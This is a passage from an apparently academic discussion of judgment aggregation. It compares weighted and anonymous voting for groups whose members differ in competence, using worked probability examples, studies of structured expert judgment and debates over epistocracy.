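Otherwise, either authority or unanimity has to be limited. A member's authority could lapse whenever it conflicts with a unanimous judgment or with another member's authority. The committee could then reject q, but it would also have to reject p or the conditional, and would need a further rule to decide which expert to overrule. Sen preferred to limit unanimity. For personal liberty, Dietrich and List regard this as a choice between values. For expert authority, the choice is partly factual, because one policy may lead to true judgments more often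 than the other, depending on how competent the members are and how their errors are related.

Suppose that, of the three judges with different specialities, judge 1 accepts only the contract, judge 2 accepts only the breach, and judge 3 rejects everything, so that all three reject liability. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of a contract are the specialist's 9 divided by 1.5 for each of the other two judges, or 4 to 1. The contract and the breach therefore each have a probability of 80%, and the defendant is liable with a probability of 64%. The court does better to follow its specialists on each premise than to accept the unanimous verdict. If the specialists are right only 70% of the time on their own premises, the probability of liability falls to 26%, and the court should respect the unanimous verdict. Liability is more likely than not only if the specialists are right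 more than about 84.5% of the time.

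## The case for anonymity when expertise differs

Weighted voting makes a group more accurate if the group knows how competent each member is. Many groups know only that some members judge better than others, not which ones. Such a group can do best by ignoring who cast each vote, even if it cares only about accuracy.

### When nothing distinguishes the members

Suppose a group of five knows that two of its members have a competence of 0.9 and the other three 0.6, but any two of them are equally likely to be the experts. As far as the group can tell, each vote is equally good evidence. The same reasoning applies to any agenda, provided that every assignment of competences to members is as likely as the same competences in a different order. The most accurate rule is then anonymous:

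1. Suppose J is the correct judgment set. The probability that the members submit the profile P is an average over all the possible assignments of competences.
2. Let P' be a reordering of P. Each assignment has an equally likely counterpart that reorders the competences in the same way, and P' is as probable under the counterpart as P is under the original. The two averages are therefore equal.
3. This holds for every J, so P and P' are equally strong evidence for each judgment set.
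4. A rule that returns the most probable judgment sets, including any that tie, therefore gives the same result for P and P'.

Abramowitz and Mattei call majority voting the only reasonable rule for a single question when nobody knows anything about the experts. In the group of five, if the members err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 majority is right 74% of the time and a 4–1 majority 96%, regardless of which members form it.

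The argument also works for connected issues. Suppose one of the three judges in the contract case has a competence of 0.9 on each premise and the other two have 0.6, and the court doesn't know who the expert is. After the standard profile, {p, q, d} has a 43% chance of being entirely correct, the two sets that accept one premise have 26% each, and the set that rejects everything has 5%. These figures stay the same if the judges swap sets. If the court then learns that judge 2 is the expert, the probability that judge 2's set, {p, not-q, not-d}, is entirely correct rises to 72%, and it now matters which judge submitted which set.

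An anonymous rule can still favour the better judges if their skill shows in their answers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, start from the probability that two people who err independently will agree, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) for competences a and b. In the group of five, an expert agrees with the other members 64% of the time on average, and a weaker member only 55%. As long as people are right more often than not, those who agree most with the rest tend to be the most accurate.

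Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more often with their peers are also more accurate. They studied 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, 90 forecasters of geopolitical events and 99 people guessing which of two cities is larger. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other three groups. Using agreement to estimate accuracy requires no answer key, but it does require many questions, since three issues are too few to distinguish 64% from 55%. It can also fail when some members share the same errors, because those errors increase their agreement with one another.

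### The cost of weighting the wrong members

In the group of five, giving the two experts double weight raises accuracy from 87.7% to 92.7%. Suppose two weaker members get the double weight instead. Both are right 36% of the time, and the group is then right too. They disagree 48% of the time, and the two experts and the remaining member then decide by majority and are right 91.8% of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.918, or 80.1%.

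| Members with double weight | Number of such pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts | 1 | 92.7% |
| One expert and one other | 6 | 87.3% |
| Two others | 3 | 80.1% |
| Nobody (simple majority) | | 87.7% |

The right weights raise accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, and the wrong ones lower it by 7.6. If these are the only two possibilities, the group has to identify the right pair about 61% of the time to break even. Finding only one of the experts is slightly worse than not weighting at all. Picking a pair at random gives an accuracy of 85.6%.

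A short test can be enough to pass the break-even point. Suppose each member answers ten test questions and is as competent on them as on the real issue. The two highest scorers get double weight, with ties broken by lot. This picks both experts 78% of the time and one of them in nearly all other cases, so the group is right 91.5% of the time. In this example, the case for equal weights is strong only while the group has no information about its members. Real tests are usually less closely related to the question at hand.

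Abramowitz and Mattei give a case in which even a poor assessor does well. The assessor is right only 60% of the time and estimates each expert's competence by how often the two of them would agree. In their example of five experts, the best rule follows one person and is right 90% of the time. Although the assessor's weights are far too small, the group using them is still right 89.8% of the time. This is because the assessor underrates all the experts but ranks them correctly. The double weights in the table do harm because their ranking is wrong.

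Abramowitz and Mattei also cite work by Eyal Baharad and colleagues, who found that the best weights do little better than equal ones when competences follow a truncated bell curve. The gain depends on how widely the members' competences vary.

### Shared errors

The log-odds weights assume that members err independently. If two members rely on the same report, their votes are closer to one piece of evidence than two, so a rule that gives both extra weight counts that evidence too heavily.

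Suppose two members have a competence of 0.7 and three have 0.6. If all five err independently, weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 are the best possible and raise accuracy to 76.2%, from 75.0% under simple majority. But suppose the two better members always vote alike, because they trained together and use the same sources. The weighted vote always follows them and is right 70% of the time. Simple majority lets the other three overrule them if all three agree, and is right 72% of the time. No rule does better than simple majority here, even though the group knows every member's competence exactly.

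How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Kevin Wilson studied experts on professional panels and found that very few had strongly correlated errors. Kurvers and colleagues found moderate correlations in all four of their datasets.

Dietrich and List model situations where evidence occasionally misleads the whole group, so that each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If this happens in one case out of ten, a very large group deciding by majority will almost certainly be wrong in those cases, so its accuracy cannot rise much above 90%. No set of weights can correct this kind of shared error, because reweighting only transfers influence from one misled member to another.

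### Equal and unequal weights in practice

The longest series of comparisons comes from structured expert judgment, a method that Roger Cooke developed for questions such as how fast ice sheets will melt. Experts estimate each quantity by giving a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. They also answer calibration questions from their field, to which the analysts know or will learn the true answers. An expert's weight depends on the product of two scores: *statistical accuracy*, which is high if the truth falls outside the expert's ranges about as often as it should, and *informativeness*, which is high if the ranges are narrow. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

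Analysts can rarely check the experts' answers to the main questions, so they cross-validate, calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and comparing the methods on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, performance weights did better in 32 studies, so part of that apparent advantage came from fitting the weights to the test questions.

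Earlier results were mixed. Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. These researchers removed one question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the other questions. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that question.

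*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. They produced much narrower ranges but had slightly lower statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Their advantage therefore depends on how much the user values narrow ranges.

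Averaging the experts' middle values typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance weighting. Combining their full ranges with equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of their middle values was 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle value close to 200, with or without performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how sure they were, which an anonymous rule can also do.

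Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better or only luckier. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences between experts were due only to luck, a real panel's average statistical accuracy would beat the typical shuffled panel's about half the time. It did so in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

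Even when experts differ in skill, it can be hard to identify the more skilled ones. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to full weight depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights. These studies all concern numerical estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no judgments.

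The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and others of more than 20,000 yes-or-no diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Pooling the diagnoses with equal weights beat the best doctor in the group only if the doctors were similarly accurate. For example, if three doctors have competences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, their majority is right 95% of the time, but with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 it is right only 79% of the time, so asking the best doctor is better. The study did not test a weighted vote, which could have combined the advantages of pooling and of relying on the best doctor.

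If a hospital doesn't know which of its doctors is best and picks one at random, it can expect only average accuracy. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, had 13 chiropractors and radiologists examine 300 X-rays of the lower back. They drew 250 random groups of each of four sizes, from three to nine readers, and in every group the majority did better overall than the average member. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that majority voting and two other rules, one of them weighted, all detect more cancers on mammograms than single radiologists do.

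Measuring skill and pooling answers can also work together. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* studies people who decide whether two photographs show the same face. It reports that choosing team members by their test scores made groups modestly more accurate, and that pooling the members' answers improved accuracy further.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) suggests when unequal weights are useful in forecasting. Its "experts" are computer models. Equal weights worked well on average, but where one model was bad, they raised the squared error 9.7% above that of the base model. Weights that adapted to the models' performance reduced this excess to 2.8%. They stayed almost equal nearly everywhere and moved away from equality only where one model was clearly better.

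The usefulness of past performance also depends on the length of the track record. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) combines past performance with the pattern of current forecasts. For economic forecasters with limited records, its largest gains were over methods that use only past performance. In a second dataset with more history, its largest gains were over methods that ignore past performance. Past performance also became more useful as the pool grew from 5 to 15 to 50 forecasters.

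### Who may rank the members

A group might know who its better judges are and still have reason not to give them more votes. John Stuart Mill made the classic proposal for extra votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he argued that nearly all adults should have a vote but that better-educated people should have several. He would have excluded anyone who could not read, write and do basic arithmetic, who paid no taxes, or who received poor relief from their parish. He suggested using occupation as a rough guide to who should get extra votes, with more for a foreman than for a labourer, and wanted examinations through which even the poorest could qualify. But he insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community for the benefit of their own class. Mill thought it was an insult to have no vote at all, but that only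 a fool would be offended to hear that someone else knew better.

David Estlund, who coined the word *epistocracy* for rule by the knowledgeable, accepts that some people know more about politics than others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that knowing more entitles anyone to rule. A doctor may know what is best for a patient without having any right to impose it. Estlund holds that political power must be justifiable in terms that all qualified (roughly, reasonable) points of view can accept. No ranking of citizens by competence meets this standard, because any such ranking is open to reasonable objection.

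Estlund applies this objection to Mill's scheme. Educated voters may know more but also share biases, for example because they come disproportionately from certain classes or races. Correcting for the known biases would not be enough, because someone could reasonably suspect that unidentified ones remain. Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't require ranking voters by competence. The objection is related to the problem of shared errors, but it requires only a reasonable suspicion that such errors exist, not proof.

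Defenders of epistocracy reply that equal votes need justifying too. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a defendant would have a legitimate complaint against an ignorant or irrational jury, and that citizens have a similar complaint against an incompetent electorate, whose decisions bind them. He denies that a person's number of votes has to express their worth. To address biased samples, he discusses a scheme in which everyone votes and takes a quiz, and statisticians estimate what the public would have chosen if it had been fully informed, with its demographic make-up unchanged. He suggests settling the dispute over who counts as competent by letting all citizens vote on the standard.

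The last suggestion answers part of Estlund's objection, because everyone has an equal say in choosing the standard. But the minority who reject that standard still have less say in every later vote, which is harder to accept than losing a single vote. Even Manfredi, who proposes weighting members by test scores, grants that a difference in knowledge does not in itself justify unequal influence.

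Estlund's argument is much weaker for a panel that advises on bridge safety. Its members don't have to live under its decisions as citizens live under laws, they can decline to serve, and they were selected for their knowledge. That selection is poor evidence of equal skill, since about three quarters of the 530 experts studied by Cooke and colleagues failed a standard statistical test of whether their stated uncertainty matched the facts. Cooke and colleagues observe that selection still makes it seem natural to treat everyone on the panel equally. A member who receives little weight may feel slighted, but people who cross the bridge have the stronger claim. A court is in between, since its members are professionals but its judgments are binding.

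### Facts and values

Competence makes sense only for questions with a correct answer. Expertise in hydrology helps a person judge whether a dam would prevent floods, but not whether preventing them is worth the loss of a valley. Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers too, but a group would need to agree on some of those answers before it could measure who is good at finding them, and its members often disagree about them.

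Many decisions depend on both kinds of question. A council could give its engineers extra weight on whether a dam would work, count everyone equally on whether it would be worth the loss, and build it only if both answers are yes. This restricts unequal weights to the question that justifies them, but it can override a unanimous view, as in the liberal paradox. Suppose a council of five includes two engineers, whose votes count double on the first question. The engineers think the dam would work but wouldn't be worth the loss, and the other three think it would be worth the loss but wouldn't work. The engineers win the first vote by four to three, the others win the second by three to two, and the council builds a dam that all five members oppose. This can't happen with equal votes on both questions, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would support building the dam.

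The council also has to decide which questions are factual. Whether a risk is "acceptable" depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate, even though the question sounds technical. Members who expect to be given more weight on factual questions have a reason to classify more questions as factual.

### Contesting and gaming the weights

Once weights depend on a measurement, members have a reason to influence it. Under Manfredi's proposal, members write and review the test questions, so they can help their allies. In a dispute over a housing project, opponents could write difficult questions about its environmental effects, which their allies have studied, and give low ratings to questions about rents. Manfredi does not analyze such strategies and leaves them for further research.

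When weights depend on agreement with others, a member has a simpler way to gain weight in future, which is to guess what most people will say and say the same. If many members do this, their answers agree more but contain less information, and agreement stops being a sign of skill.

Cooke's scoring system removes one of these incentives. Colson and Cooke report that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected score by stating their real beliefs, so they gain nothing by pretending to be more or less certain. This property depends on the cut-off for statistical accuracy, and a simpler version without an optimised cut-off lacks it. An expert can still give honest answers to the calibration questions and slanted ones to the main questions, whose true answers may never be known.

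Choosing the calibration questions can also be contentious. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on them often took longer than writing them. Cooke and colleagues add that an official who cannot explain the weights to a superior is unlikely to adopt them. Equal weights avoid these problems, and that may matter more than a small gain in accuracy when a group makes minor decisions or meets only once.

### Ignoring names but not scores

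A group doesn't have to choose between ignoring everything about its members and attaching fixed weights to their names. It can include a measure of competence in the input. Each member i then contributes a pair (Ji, si), where Ji is a judgment set and si is a test score or track record. The rule is anonymous in this wider sense if reordering the pairs never changes the result:

F((Jπ(1), sπ(1)), ..., (Jπ(n), sπ(n))) = F((J1, s1), ..., (Jn, sn))

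for every permutation π of the members. If a high scorer and a low scorer swap judgment sets but keep their scores, the result may change. If they swap scores as well, it must stay the same. Ordinary anonymity is the special case in which the rule makes no use of the scores.

The argument from ignorance also applies when members have different scores. If nothing except their scores distinguishes the members beforehand, reordering the pairs of judgment sets and scores leaves the probability of each judgment set unchanged, so the most accurate rule is anonymous in the wider sense. A name is useful as evidence only because of what people know about that person, and a group can record that knowledge openly in the input. Slavkovik's objection to anonymity is convincing for rules whose only input is a list of judgment sets, but a rule that also uses scores can meet her demand without treating anyone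 differently because of who they are.

However, the wider condition is much weaker than ordinary anonymity. If any member can have any score, it still excludes a fixed dictator, by the same swapping argument. But it allows a rule that always adopts the highest scorer's judgments, and if scores never change, the same person then decides every case. This is a realistic possibility, since in 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies the best-performing set of weights put all the weight on one expert.

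The condition also depends on what counts as a score. If the "track record" includes job titles or years of service, a rule can favour the presiding judge without naming them. A group that wants the condition to have any effect should therefore use only measures that predict accuracy, let every member earn a high score, and never let a higher score reduce a member's influence.

Manfredi's proposal fits this description, because the weights come from a test that everyone takes before each vote. The theorem about the average share of weight behind the correct answer applies to weights that follow true competence, not test scores. The numerical comparisons of accuracy cover groups of 501 members and tests of ten questions. They use a bell-curve approximation and do not simulate people writing, reviewing and answering the questions.

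In the calculations, the gains from weighting votes are largest when average competence is close to 0.5. Suppose a third of the members have a competence of 0.40, a third 0.50 and a third 0.63, for an average of 0.51. Under the same approximation, simple majority is right about 67% of the time. Weights equal to the members' competences raise this to 89%, and log-odds weights raise it to over 99.9%, partly by giving the least competent third negative weights. If average competence is 0.55, simple majority is already right almost 99% of the time, so weighting can add little.

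In practice, the weights would have to come from test scores, and they would depend greatly on the formula chosen. Manfredi gives one point for each correct answer and, to discourage guessing, deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong one. With four options per question, the deduction is a third of a point. The table shows the weights that two of Manfredi's formulas give for a ten-question test.

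| Correct answers | Weight equal to the score | Log-odds version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

Under the log-odds version, a single mistake removes more than half of a member's weight, although it could easily be bad luck. A member with six correct answers has a negative weight, even though someone who guessed at random would expect only two or three correct answers. The formula treats a test score of 0.5 as a competence of 0.5, but a person can miss several hard questions about a topic and still be right about the main issue more often than not. Making the weight equal to the score avoids negative weights and reduces the effect of a single mistake, but loses some of the gain in accuracy.
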